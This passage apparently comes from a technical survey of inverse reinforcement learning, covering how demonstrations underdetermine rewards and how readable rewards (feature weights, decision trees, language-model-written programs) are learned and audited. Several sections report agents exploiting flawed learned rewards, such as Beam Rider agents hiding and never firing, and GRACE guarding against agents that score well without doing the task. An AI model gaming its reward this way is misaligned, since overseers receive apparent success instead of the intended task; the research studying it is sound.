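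How much demonstrations reveal about the reward depends on how the expert acts. An expert who always chooses among the best actions reveals the least. Any reward fits if it makes exactly the same actions best, and in states the expert never visits it can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there the better choice. An expert who sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, is more informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that such an expert's policy leaves only shaping and redistribution undetermined, and that recordings of the expert also leave undetermined the rewards of transitions nobody can reach. The policy determines the reward's scale because the frequency of mistakes shows how much worse the mistaken actions are, provided the observer knows how error-prone the expert is.

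### Two shoppers

Consider the shop when the chance $p$ of catching a thief is 0.4. For the shopper who minds only the fine, stealing nets 60 − 40 = 20 on average and paying nets 30. A second shopper doesn't care about the fine but objects to theft, and counts every theft as a loss of 40 whether or not anyone notices. For this shopper, stealing also nets 20. Both of them pay. If they occasionally slip, they slip equally often, because each is choosing between the same two averages. Endless recordings from this shop would not tell them apart. (The stricter customer from earlier, who subtracts 100 for every theft, would slip less often, and enough recordings could reveal that.)

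In a shop where $p$ is 0.1, the two shoppers part ways:

| What the shopper minds | Payoff if not caught | Payoff if caught | Average at $p = 0.4$ | Average at $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine | 60 | −40 | 20 | 50 |
| Theft itself | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Getting away with it | −140 | 260 | 20 | −100 |

Paying nets 30 in both shops, so the first shopper now steals and the second still pays. The third row describes someone who would steal only to get arrested. That reward function is absurd, but it fits the recordings from the first shop exactly as well as the other two.

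The −100 at the end of that row is arbitrary. Any other number would have worked, because two payoffs are free and the first shop fixes only one average of them. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result. For any average payoffs chosen for the actions in a new environment, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives those payoffs wherever the transition probabilities differ from the old ones. They conclude that the learned reward can be "essentially unconstrained in the deployment environment", although the result requires a reward that can depend on the next state, as a fine does.

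Given demonstrations from either shopper at $p = 0.4$, an algorithm could output any row of the table. A person could read that row in seconds and still not know which shopper had produced the demonstrations. Arnold and colleagues criticise IRL in general on the same grounds, arguing that a learner shown the right behaviour in every state may be able to reproduce it without identifying the reward that explains it.

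### What one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit an expert who acts with some randomness. Their expert maximises the discounted reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, $\lambda$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, and therefore takes every action at least occasionally. Suppose an observer knows this expert's policy $\bar\pi$ perfectly, along with $\lambda$, the discount factor and the transition probabilities $T$. For any function $v$ that gives each state a number, there is exactly one reward

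$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \bar\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

that makes $\bar\pi$ the best policy and $v$ its value function, the expected return from each state with the bonus included. The observer can choose $v$ freely.

The theorem reflects an ambiguity in the policy. An expert may choose an action often because it brings a high immediate reward or because it leads to high rewards later, and the policy doesn't show which. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy puts only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints on them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so $n$ degrees of freedom remain. In a problem with 20 states and 5 actions, the reward has 100 numbers, and perfect knowledge of the expert's policy leaves 20 degrees of freedom.

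### Watching in a second environment

As the example of the two shoppers suggests, an obvious remedy is to observe the expert in another setting as well. Economists rely on similar variation. Rawat and Rust note that economists can sometimes predict a policy's effect without inferring anyone's preferences, if the policy has varied enough in the past.

Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two environments can be enough to determine the reward, apart from an added constant. If the expert has the same reward in both, the formula above gives two expressions for it. Setting them equal eliminates the reward and leaves $nk$ linear equations in the $2n$ unknown state values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the state values, and therefore the reward, each up to a constant. Demonstrations can't determine the reward's constant, because adding the same number to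 every reward doesn't affect behaviour.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain when two environments differ enough to identify the reward. They don't if the true reward can be shaped into the same wrong reward in both, using a different potential in each. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities or in how heavily the expert discounts the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a patient expert and an impatient one in the same environment, and gives an exact condition under which watching both identifies the reward up to a constant.

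The two shops don't pass this test. Cao and colleagues' reward depends only on the state and the action, so their theorem applies only if getting caught is a separate state in which the fine is charged. Comparing $p = 0.4$ with $p = 0.1$ then distinguishes the shopper who fears the fine from the one who objects to theft. But the shops differ only in the odds of getting caught, so any potential that gives caught and uncaught thieves the same value shapes the reward identically in both. The misleading reward that gives 100 for picking up the trinket is an example, and even demonstrations from shops with every possible $p$ would not rule it out. If rewards may also depend on the next state, no change to the transition probabilities can rule out potential shaping. Only demonstrations from an expert with a different discount factor could do so.

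Environments that differ only slightly are a problem in practice, because real recordings are finite. In the shop, the difference between the payoffs for getting caught and getting away equals the change in the average payoff of theft divided by the change in $p$. If the observer's estimate of the change in average payoff is off by 1, the calculated difference is off by about 3 when $p$ goes from 0.4 to 0.1, but by 100 when $p$ goes from 0.4 to 0.39.

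### Choosing where to watch

An observer who can set up environments can look for the ones that reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this, with guarantees. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is random in the way Cao and colleagues describe, with a known amount of randomness. The learner picks one environment at a time from a fixed list and asks for demonstrations in it.

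The algorithm measures an environment's usefulness by how much the expert's best policy there would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. If the policy wouldn't change at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal that part of the reward. The algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks whichever environment would provide the most information about the parts it has still estimated poorly.

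Villin and colleagues measure success by training an agent on the learned reward and checking how far it falls short of the expert in the worst environment on the list. After the first phase, their bound on this shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are on the list. For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term for the parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce that term.

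In one experiment, the learner chose among 100 mazes of 49 squares, each with up to three reachable goals. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. This version often chose unsolvable mazes. In an open maze with every goal walled off, the expert wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same.

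Another experiment bears on the claim that a reward survives a change of environment better than a policy does. Villin and colleagues gave several methods 100 demonstrations and tested them in 1,000 new environments. When the demonstrations came from a varied set of ten environments, the worst-case shortfall was 0.126 for the version that skipped the first phase and 0.196 for cycling. With demonstrations from only one environment, the shortfall was 0.244 for IRL and 0.200 for a behavioural clone, so the learned reward carried over worse than a copy of the expert's actions. These were small random problems with 20 states, but the result is what we would expect from the theory, because a reward learned from one environment is partly arbitrary and an agent that plans with it will act on the arbitrary part.

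Asking questions can reveal differences in reward that watching behaviour can't. Skalse and colleagues show that an unlimited supply of noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, with a known pattern of errors, determines the reward of every possible transition. Asking the two shoppers whether they would rather steal and get caught or steal and get away with it would immediately distinguish them, because the first has a strong preference and the second is indifferent.

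### Keeping every reward that fits

A more cautious response is to compute the whole set of rewards that fit, often called the feasible set, and postpone choosing among them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared limit $\epsilon$ on how far their return can fall below the best possible. A reward stays in the set if, under that reward, every demonstrator is within their limit. In the shop example, if a paying customer's declared limit is 5, every reward under which stealing nets at most 35 stays in the set.

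These conditions are linear in the reward and an auxiliary list of state values, so a linear program can search the set. Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can approach the one an optimal expert would have given, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators' weaknesses vary enough that together they rule out the wrong rewards. This result requires the declared limits to be true, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the correct reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

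They tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. To score a learned reward, they measured how much less the truly best policy earned under that reward than the policy that maximized it. With their method, this gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past most of the shortcuts.

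They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calculation tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and got the others wrong. The trained model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy version. A model that gave every answer the same score would have got 50%.

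Even complete success here leaves a large set of possible rewards, because many rewards would also fit an optimal expert's behaviour. The set always includes the constant reward. To get a single reward to train on, Kim and colleagues choose the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline, such as acting at random.

A printed reward is therefore one member of the feasible set, and the demonstrations support a statement about it only if that statement is true of every member. In the table of shoppers, "paying beats stealing by 10 when $p$ is 0.4" is true of all three rows, but "theft is worth less than paying even if nobody notices" is true of only two, so the demonstrations don't support it. If the feasible set is written as linear conditions, a program can check such statements by finding the largest and smallest values a quantity takes across the set.

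The rewards that fit demonstrations from a single environment have little in common. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the demonstrations supply only the term $\lambda\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)$, which is the expert's policy in another form. Anything else a reader learns from the reward comes from knowledge of the environment and from whatever assumption was used to choose $v$. This weakens the main reason for reading a reward, which is to predict behaviour in circumstances where nobody has watched the expert.

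This ambiguity matters less to someone checking a reward before an agent trains on it. Suppose the algorithm observes the shopper who fears the fine and happens to return the reward in the second row. An agent that learns to maximise that reward will pay in both shops, so the person checking it would be right to approve it. They would be wrong only to conclude that the expert objects to theft itself.

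### Would a preference for simple rewards settle it?

Preferring the simplest reward that fits the demonstrations rules out many contrived alternatives, such as the shopper who wants to be arrested. But it doesn't reliably choose among the rewards that are left.

The simplest reward is a constant, so a preference for simple rewards needs a second rule that excludes constants. Kim and colleagues' comparison with a poor baseline is one such rule, and a different baseline could lead to a different reward.

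The rewards of the two plausible shoppers are also about equally simple. "Lose 100 if caught" and "lose 40 for any theft" each take one number and one condition. The features the designer supplied determine which is shorter to write. If the data has a column for arrests but none for unpaid goods, the fear of the fine will look simpler. If it has a column for unpaid goods but none for arrests, the objection to theft will look simpler. The second case is more dangerous for an auditor who wants to know what the watched shopper will do next, because the simpler description is also the more reassuring one.

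The simplest choice of state values $v$ is to make them all equal. The reward is then the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, apart from a constant. This choice amounts to assuming that the expert considers only the next reward, and Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly make that assumption.

A better version of the objection restricts the form of the reward instead of its length, by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can then be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, and that the assumption can be refuted. A state-only reward fits the expert only if a system with far more equations than unknowns has a solution, and for most policies it has none. A solution is some evidence for the assumption, though a reward that depends on actions could still have produced the same behaviour.

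Cao and colleagues give two conditions under which this works. First, all the environment's states must be linked, directly or through a chain, where two states are directly linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Second, either every action has only one possible outcome, or each state offers at least as many truly different actions as it has possible next states. The shop doesn't meet the second condition. A shopper who walks out with an unpaid trinket may or may not get caught, and has no action that leads to one of those outcomes without risking the other. The shopper's choices therefore depend only on the average reward of the two outcomes, and a state-only reward can still describe either a fear of the fine or an objection to theft.

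## Rewards written as weighted features, decision trees and programs

Because many rewards fit the same demonstrations, a researcher can restrict the search to rewards that people can read. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez do this in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, and acknowledge that other readable rewards may explain the same experts' decisions. If a readable reward explains the expert's decisions about as well as a neural network does, the researcher gives up almost nothing by choosing it.

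To measure how much performance is lost by using a readable reward, researchers usually train one agent on it and another on a neural reward, then compare how well the two agents do the task. This shows whether the readable form holds enough information to train a capable agent. It is weaker evidence that the reward captures the right norm, because an agent can do well at the task even when trained on a wrong reward.

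### Weighted features

The simplest readable form is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving styles. The size of a weight does not always show how much a feature matters, and its sign does not always show whether the expert likes or dislikes it.

Suppose an expert drives at a constant 20 metres per second. One feature gives the gap to the car ahead in metres and another gives it in seconds. Three rewards fit the recordings equally well, but they disagree once the driver slows down:

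| Reward | Value of a 2-second gap at 20 m/s | Value of a 2-second gap at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × metres | 4 | 2 |
| 2 × seconds | 4 | 4 |
| 4 × seconds − 0.1 × metres | 4 | 6 |

At 20 metres per second, weights of 0.1 and 2 express the same preference, although the first looks tiny and the second substantial. The reward in the last row seems to describe a driver who dislikes having many metres of space.

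Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data, makes the sizes of the weights easier to compare, but it doesn't help with features that move together. The two gap features become exact copies, so the recordings determine only the sum of their weights. A penalty on squared weights would split that sum equally, making each feature look half as important as the gap really is. Scaling also makes the weights depend on how much the expert's behaviour happened to vary. A collision feature that is zero in every recording has no variation to divide by, even if avoiding collisions is what the driver cares about most.

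Somebody also has to choose the features. Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, automate this step for simulated robots. Their candidates are the robot's state variables and products of up to three of them. HalfCheetah, a running robot, has 17 state variables, which gives 1,139 candidates if every product counts. The method has three steps:

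1. Estimate how probable each recorded trajectory is, from how common its states and its moves between states are across all the recordings.
2. Test each candidate separately for how well its total over a trajectory predicts the logarithm of that probability. The maximum-entropy model assumes that more probable trajectories have higher rewards, so a good predictor is likely to be part of the reward.
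3. Keep the best few candidates and fit their weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

For contrast, Baimukashev and colleagues add trajectories from a barely trained agent and label them as improbable. The method never uses the true reward, but it assumes that whatever is typical of the expert is also what the expert wants. A feature could therefore pass the test only because the robot's body forces every good runner to move that way. Because the method tests candidates one at a time, it also accepts near-copies of the same feature, which brings back the problem of the two gap features.

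The resulting rewards have between 10 and 20 weights, compared with 609 parameters in the neural rewards that Baimukashev and colleagues used for comparison. They trained agents on both kinds and scored them with the true reward:

| Robot | Selected features | AIRL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 | 5,264 | 2,186 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 3,108 | 1,856 | 872 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 2,110 | 1,289 | 628 | 2,901 |
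| Ant | 2,236 | −1,189 | −389 | 1,970 |

The readable reward beat the neural ones on every robot. Baimukashev and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, since adversarial methods usually need more than the 150 trajectories available. On three of the robots, though, the agent trained on the readable reward still fell 19% to 27% short of the expert.

For HalfCheetah, the whole reward fits on two lines, here with the largest weights first:

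$$R = 1.59s_8 - 1.24s_9^2 + 1.03s_{10}^2s_5 - 0.83s_0s_2s_6 + 0.57s_{11}s_8 + 0.57s_1s_3$$
$$\quad - 0.38s_2s_6 + 0.31s_1s_6 + 0.21s_0s_{11}s_8 + 0.21s_0^2s_8 - 0.06s_{16}s_8 - 0.03s_0s_8$$

Baimukashev and colleagues identify $s_8$ as forward velocity, so its large positive weight matches the true reward for running forwards. To check this reading, they changed the weight on $s_8$. The robot's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17 when they doubled the weight and fell to 0.09 when they halved it, though speeds varied a lot within each case.

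Other parts of the formula are harder to read correctly. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that the negative coefficients of $s_2$ and $s_{16}$, which they describe as rotation speeds, correspond to the true reward's penalty on effort. But a penalty on effort should discourage strong movement in both directions. The only term with $s_{16}$ is $-0.06s_{16}s_8$, which penalises rotation one way and rewards it the other. The terms with $s_2$ change sign whenever $s_6$ does. They also don't discuss $s_{10}^2s_5$, which has the third-largest weight, 1.03. Baimukashev and colleagues seem to have misread some of the formula even though it has only twelve terms and no hidden parts, which makes it about as transparent as a learned reward can be.

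### Reading what fraudsters want

Features are easier to interpret when people have named them in advance. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies IRL to payment fraud at Ant International, a payment company. The "experts" are fraudsters, and the purpose is to generate realistic fraud for training detectors and to help analysts understand how fraudsters work.

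Each demonstration is a sequence of payments. The state is the history of earlier payments and their outcomes, and an action specifies the next payment's card, device, amount, waiting time and other details. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, some of which combine an outcome with the fraudster's response. One feature is 1 when the system has just rejected a payment as risky and the fraudster tries another card on the same device. Without such combinations, switching cards would add the same amount to the reward after a success as after a rejection.

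He and colleagues tested what the combinations add by removing them from the reward. The synthetic fraud raised the AUC of the company's own detector, a measure of how well it ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones, by 0.393 percentage points with the combinations and lowered it by 0.257 points without them. The simplest readable form was therefore too simple for this task, but a somewhat longer list of features was enough to make the synthetic fraud improve the detector.

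The way the weights are learned affects what they mean. Training adjusts them much as maximum-entropy IRL does, with an added penalty of strength $\lambda$ that pulls every weight towards zero. If training settles, and the weight of feature $k$ hasn't reached its size limit, the result is

$$w_k = \frac{\mu^E_k - \mu^\pi_k}{\lambda},$$

where $\mu^E_k$ is the feature's average in the real fraud and $\mu^\pi_k$ its average in the generated payments. At each step, the generator chooses from 64 candidate payments, 48 of which imitate changes seen in real fraud. If those candidates already include about the right amount of card switching, its weight can stay near zero even though fraudsters switch cards constantly. A small weight therefore doesn't show that they are indifferent to it.

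Analysts can interpret the weights by looking at individual payments. For each payment a fraudster actually made, He and colleagues subtract the average reward of the 64 candidates from that payment's reward, then list the features that contributed most to the difference. The subtraction cancels any part of the reward that depends only on the payment history, which removes some of the ambiguity described earlier.

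In one fraudulent sequence, this pointed to a stretch where someone rapidly tried several cards for the same amount, was rejected, and then tried again with a lower fixed amount. He and colleagues turned the pattern into a precise rule that required, among other things, a drop of at least 20% in the amount. The rule matched 35 of 885 fraudulent sequences (3.95%) and 4 of 1,604 legitimate ones (0.25%). They had formed the hypothesis by reading the reward, but could check it without the reward. An analyst could have spotted the same retries in the payment records, so the reward probably helped mainly by showing where to look.

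The company also tried the synthetic fraud in two live detectors for 30 days, which helped them catch 393 more fraudulent payments and prevent $9,738 in losses. This is evidence that the synthetic fraud is useful, but it doesn't show that analysts understand the reward correctly.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions about a situation, such as whether the goal is less than 1.16 units away. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the reward. A person can follow the path for any situation and see which answers led to its reward.

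Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez learned a tree-like reward from demonstrations to study how doctors treat low blood pressure in intensive care. Their data covered 16,502 patients in a public database of hospital records. Every half hour, the doctors could give fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, both or neither. The researchers grouped the doses into 25 possible actions.

Intensive-care doctors told Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez that they tend to think in ranges, such as an acceptable or a worrying blood pressure. The researchers therefore used a version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) whose reward divides each measurement into low, medium and high. The algorithm learns the boundaries between the ranges and a separate reward for each combination of ranges. Each added measurement triples the number of combinations, so they consulted clinicians and kept only five: blood pressure,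 heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate. That still gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. A penalty on the size of the rewards left about 73 with non-trivial values.

Making the reward readable reduced accuracy in this study. A policy trained on the readable reward chose the doctor's action 64.43% of the time, compared with 71.08% for one trained on an ordinary neural reward and 73.69% for one that imitated the doctors directly. Most of the readable version's extra errors were at high doses. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that five measurements in three ranges can't describe the most extreme cases.

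One practising intensive-care doctor reviewed the learned reward. He agreed with its general pattern, which gave high rewards for good blood pressure and urine output and low rewards for poor ones. He had expected a higher boundary for low blood pressure than the learned value of about 47, but suggested that doctors might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. He objected to some of the middling rewards because they put more weight on creatinine than on blood pressure, and these treatments have little effect on creatinine.

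The doctor objected to the parts of the reward that were least reliable. When Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez repeated the training, the combinations with the highest and lowest rewards stayed much the same, but the order of those in the middle changed. A reader couldn't have learned this from a single printed table. The doctor's explanation for the boundary at 47 also points to a weakness of expert review, since a knowledgeable reader can often find a plausible reason for a wrong number.

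### Trees learned from comparisons

Other researchers have learned reward trees from preference comparisons, in which a person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. This isn't IRL in the strict sense, but the tree that a reader sees is much the same. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, build the tree in stages:

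1. Use the comparisons to give each trajectory an overall score.
2. Spread each score evenly over the trajectory's time steps, and set each leaf's reward to the average for the steps that fall within it.
3. Split a leaf in two with a question about a single variable, choosing the question that most improves the fit. Repeat up to a maximum size.
4. Prune the tree back to the size with the best balance between predicting the comparisons and having few leaves.

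About 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of a person's time, were enough for simple tasks. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, agents trained on the trees matched an agent trained on the true reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in two others. With comparisons from 62 people, the method worked well on two of the four tasks and failed on the other two.

One failure involved a car that had to drive to a goal. Sometimes it did, but at other times it only tried to stay near its starting height on the map. The tree showed why. Its top questions correctly rewarded being close to the goal, but lower questions penalised leaving a horizontal corridor and, within the corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, which made goals on the right easier to reach. Most successful recordings therefore showed it driving straight ahead, and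 the learner treated staying in the corridor as part of the task.

Spreading the scores evenly makes this kind of mistake likely. Suppose a good trajectory scores 10 and spends nine steps in the corridor and one at the goal, while a bad one scores 0 and spends one step in the corridor and nine elsewhere. Each step of the good trajectory gets 1 and each step of the bad one gets 0, so the goal's reward is 1 and the corridor's is 9/10. An agent that stays in the corridor for ten steps then earns 9, while one that spends nine steps there and the tenth at the goal earns 9.1.

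Bewley and Lecue used the tree to explain a failure they had already seen, and they could also watch the tree change during training. In a simulated Moon landing, an early tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the final tree penalised falling too fast, and the agent slowed down before landing.

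None of the trees learned from people tested the agent's action, so every reward depended only on the state. These trees therefore share AIRL's difficulty with norms about how to do something. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) extends the method to simulated aircraft handling and reports good results with trees of about 20 leaves, small enough to read in full.

### What happens when the questions get harder

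Questions about single variables are easy to read, but they aren't much use for images, where a single pixel means very little. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, let each question combine all the inputs. At each branching point, the tree computes the probability of going left,

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(w \cdot x + b)\big),$$

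where $x$ is the input, $w$ and $b$ are learned, $\beta$ controls how decisive the split is, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For image-heavy games they put a small neural layer in front of this formula. The tree's output changes smoothly with $w$ and $b$, so standard neural-network training can fit the whole tree to preference comparisons.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues against such trees, on the grounds that rules combining several features are far harder to interpret when there are many inputs. Kalra and Brown's results partly support this. They also compare taking the reward from the tree's most likely leaf, which a person can trace, with averaging the rewards of all the leaves, weighted by their probabilities.

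The reward at the most likely leaf can differ a lot from the probability-weighted average over all leaves. If the most likely leaf has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0, and two others each have a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1, a reader who follows the most likely path will find a reward of 0, while an agent that trains on the average gets 0.6.

| Task and measure | Most likely leaf | Average of leaves | Neural reward |
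|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, usual start (out of 200) | 200.0 | 190.9 | 156.3 |
| Balancing a pole, start near the edge (out of 200) | 7.7 | 8.8 | 20.7 |
| Grid of digits 0–3 (% of best possible) | 95.3 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Grid of digits 0–9 (% of best possible) | 92.9 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Breakout (score) | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider (score) | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

For the two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, these are the best results from any version of the tree that Kalra and Brown tried. Making the reward traceable reduces performance a little in the simple tasks and a lot in the games. Kalra and Brown suspect that the reward from a single leaf is too sparse to guide learning in the games.

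The pole task is Kalra and Brown's best evidence that reading a tree can reveal a problem that doesn't show in an agent's performance. A cart has to balance a pole while staying within 2.4 units of the centre of a track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell before the cart could go too far. The learned tree has only three questions, which depend mostly on the pole's angle, and no clear boundary for the cart's position. Anyone who knew the task could see this omission before training an agent. It made no difference from the usual starting position. Near the edge of the track, however, agents trained on the learned rewards failed almost immediately, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 172 out of 200. The neural reward had the same flaw, but Kalra and Brown could find it only by training and testing an agent.

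In the grids, each square shows a handwritten digit, and the digit is the reward. Each question in the tree is a weighted sum of the image's 784 pixels, which Kalra and Brown drew as a heat map. With digits from 0 to 3 and three questions, the maps have recognisable shapes, such as the vertical stroke of a 1. With digits from 0 to 9, they used a tree with 15 questions and found it hard to say exactly how it sorted the images.

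In the games, Kalra and Brown looked at the images that each question sent most strongly to the left or right. The Breakout tree rewarded screens with missing bricks, not the moment when the ball hits a brick. The Beam Rider tree gave a reward of 0 to screens with a yellow flash, which appears when the player destroys an enemy but also when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this tree learned to hide at one side of the screen and never fire, as did agents trained on a neural reward. Again, the problem was visible in the tree before anyone trained an agent, though Kalra and Brown had to investigate the game to understand what the flash meant.

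### Programs with blanks for the expert to fill

A program can express conditions, sub-goals and calculations that would take a very large decision tree to represent. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li propose that people write the structure of the reward as a program and leave out details that are hard to set by hand. The method then infers those details from expert demonstrations. Their 2022 paper, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, applies a similar idea to reward machines, which are diagrams of the stages of a task with a reward for each move between stages. Zhou and Li replace some of the rewards with symbols and infer the symbols' values from a few demonstrations.

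For the shop, a person might write a program that gives $a$ for leaving with a paid trinket, $b$ for leaving with an unpaid one and $c$ for getting caught, then fit the three numbers to the demonstrations. The result would be very readable, partly because a person wrote most of it. Fitting could correct a value of $b$ that was too high, but it couldn't add a condition that the programmer forgot.

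### Programs written by a language model

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the whole program from demonstrations. The name stands for "Generating Rewards As Code", and the result is a Python function that takes a state and returns a number. GRACE doesn't need the true reward or a hand-written structure. It works in three phases:

1. The language model looks at some of the expert's trajectories, along with random behaviour, and writes an initial set of reward functions. It can also pick out the expert states that it thinks solve the task and treat the others as negative examples.
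2. An evolutionary search improves the functions. It picks one, with better functions more likely to be chosen, and shows the language model its code, some states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them. The language model writes a revised version. The search keeps the best functions, 20 in these experiments, and repeats this for up to 100 generations.
3. An agent trains for a limited time on the best reward so far. Its trajectories join the negative examples, in case the agent has found a way to score well without doing the task, and the search continues.

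To compare functions, GRACE uses a fitness score based on AIRL's discriminator:

$$f(r) = E_{s \in S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + E_{s \in S_n}[\log(1 - D_r(s))],$$

where $S_e$ contains the expert states, $S_n$ the negative examples, and $D_r$ is that discriminator with the program's reward in place of the neural network's output. A function scores well if it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others. Any rule that separates the two groups will do, whether or not it has anything to do with the expert's goal.

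Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with instructions such as going to a red ball or opening a door. GRACE had 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL had 2,000. This table gives success rates for some of the levels, with an agent trained on the true reward for comparison:

| Task | GRACE | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
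| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-task | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

In the multi-task setting, GRACE produced one reward program for many tasks, and agents trained on it performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On some levels they performed better, probably because GRACE's program also rewards progress, while the true reward is given only for success. These results are strong evidence that a readable reward learned from very few demonstrations can train a capable agent.

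The numbers for GRACE and GAIL are not fully comparable because the two methods had different inputs. GRACE's programs read a grid of codes for each object's type and colour, while GAIL's reward model worked from images. The multi-task program also receives each task's instruction in words, which gives it part of the goal directly.

Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels so that the language model couldn't have seen solutions online. In two of them, even the true reward produced little or no success, so we can learn almost nothing from those two about the quality of GRACE's rewards. In the third, OpenMatchingDoor, the agent has to find a key, note its colour and open the door of the same colour. With GRACE's reward, the agent succeeded 35% of the time, less than half as often as with the true reward.

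On simulated robots, GRACE matched or beat GAIL and AIRL in three of four tasks, even when the neural methods had 200 trajectories. The exception was Humanoid, the most complicated robot, where GRACE's better version scored 5,921, compared with 6,521 for GAIL, 6,512 for AIRL and 6,455 for the true reward. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled to interpret long lists of numbers. They expect code to do even worse on images, where a reward for something like walking up to a cat would be hard to write, and suggest letting the program call a trained image classifier. A reader could then see that the code rewards approaching a cat, but not how the classifier recognizes one.

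### What a reader of the code has to catch

Sapora and colleagues describe GRACE's rewards as interpretable and verifiable, but they didn't test whether people could read the code and correctly predict what it rewards. They published some of the code, which contains examples of what a reader would have to notice.

One program, more than 200 lines long, rewards an agent for setting a timer on an Android phone. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, more for each correct digit and 100 once the digits match the requested time. According to a comment in the code, the timer doesn't have to be running. That is fine if the user only wants the time entered, but not if they want an alarm to go off. The program also defaults to one minute when it can't find a number in the request, so it would reward a one-minute timer for someone who asked for "half an hour". A careful programmer could find both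 problems by reading the code, but finding them in a neural network would be much harder.

It is also hard to tell which parts of a program came from the expert. In the phone experiment, the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calendar and the calculator, so a reward that only checked whether the clock app was open would have separated most of them from the expert's states. Sapora and colleagues also let the language model discard expert states it labeled unnecessary. The detailed rules about digits therefore probably draw heavily on information about timers from the language model's training.

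GRACE needs so few demonstrations in large part because of this prior knowledge, which usually helps. But the prior knowledge can also determine parts of the reward function that the demonstrations don't. Given recordings of an honest customer in the guarded shop, a language model would probably write a rule against theft, because that is the conventional explanation. A fear of fines would fit the recordings equally well, and someone reading the code couldn't tell that the choice came from the language model rather than the recordings.

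Reward programs can also mix the goal with guidance on how to reach it. When a correct reward isn't enough to train an agent, GRACE has the language model rewrite it so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's trajectories. This helped agents learn to open two doors in a row. But the rewrite isn't limited to potential-based shaping, so it can change which behaviour is best.

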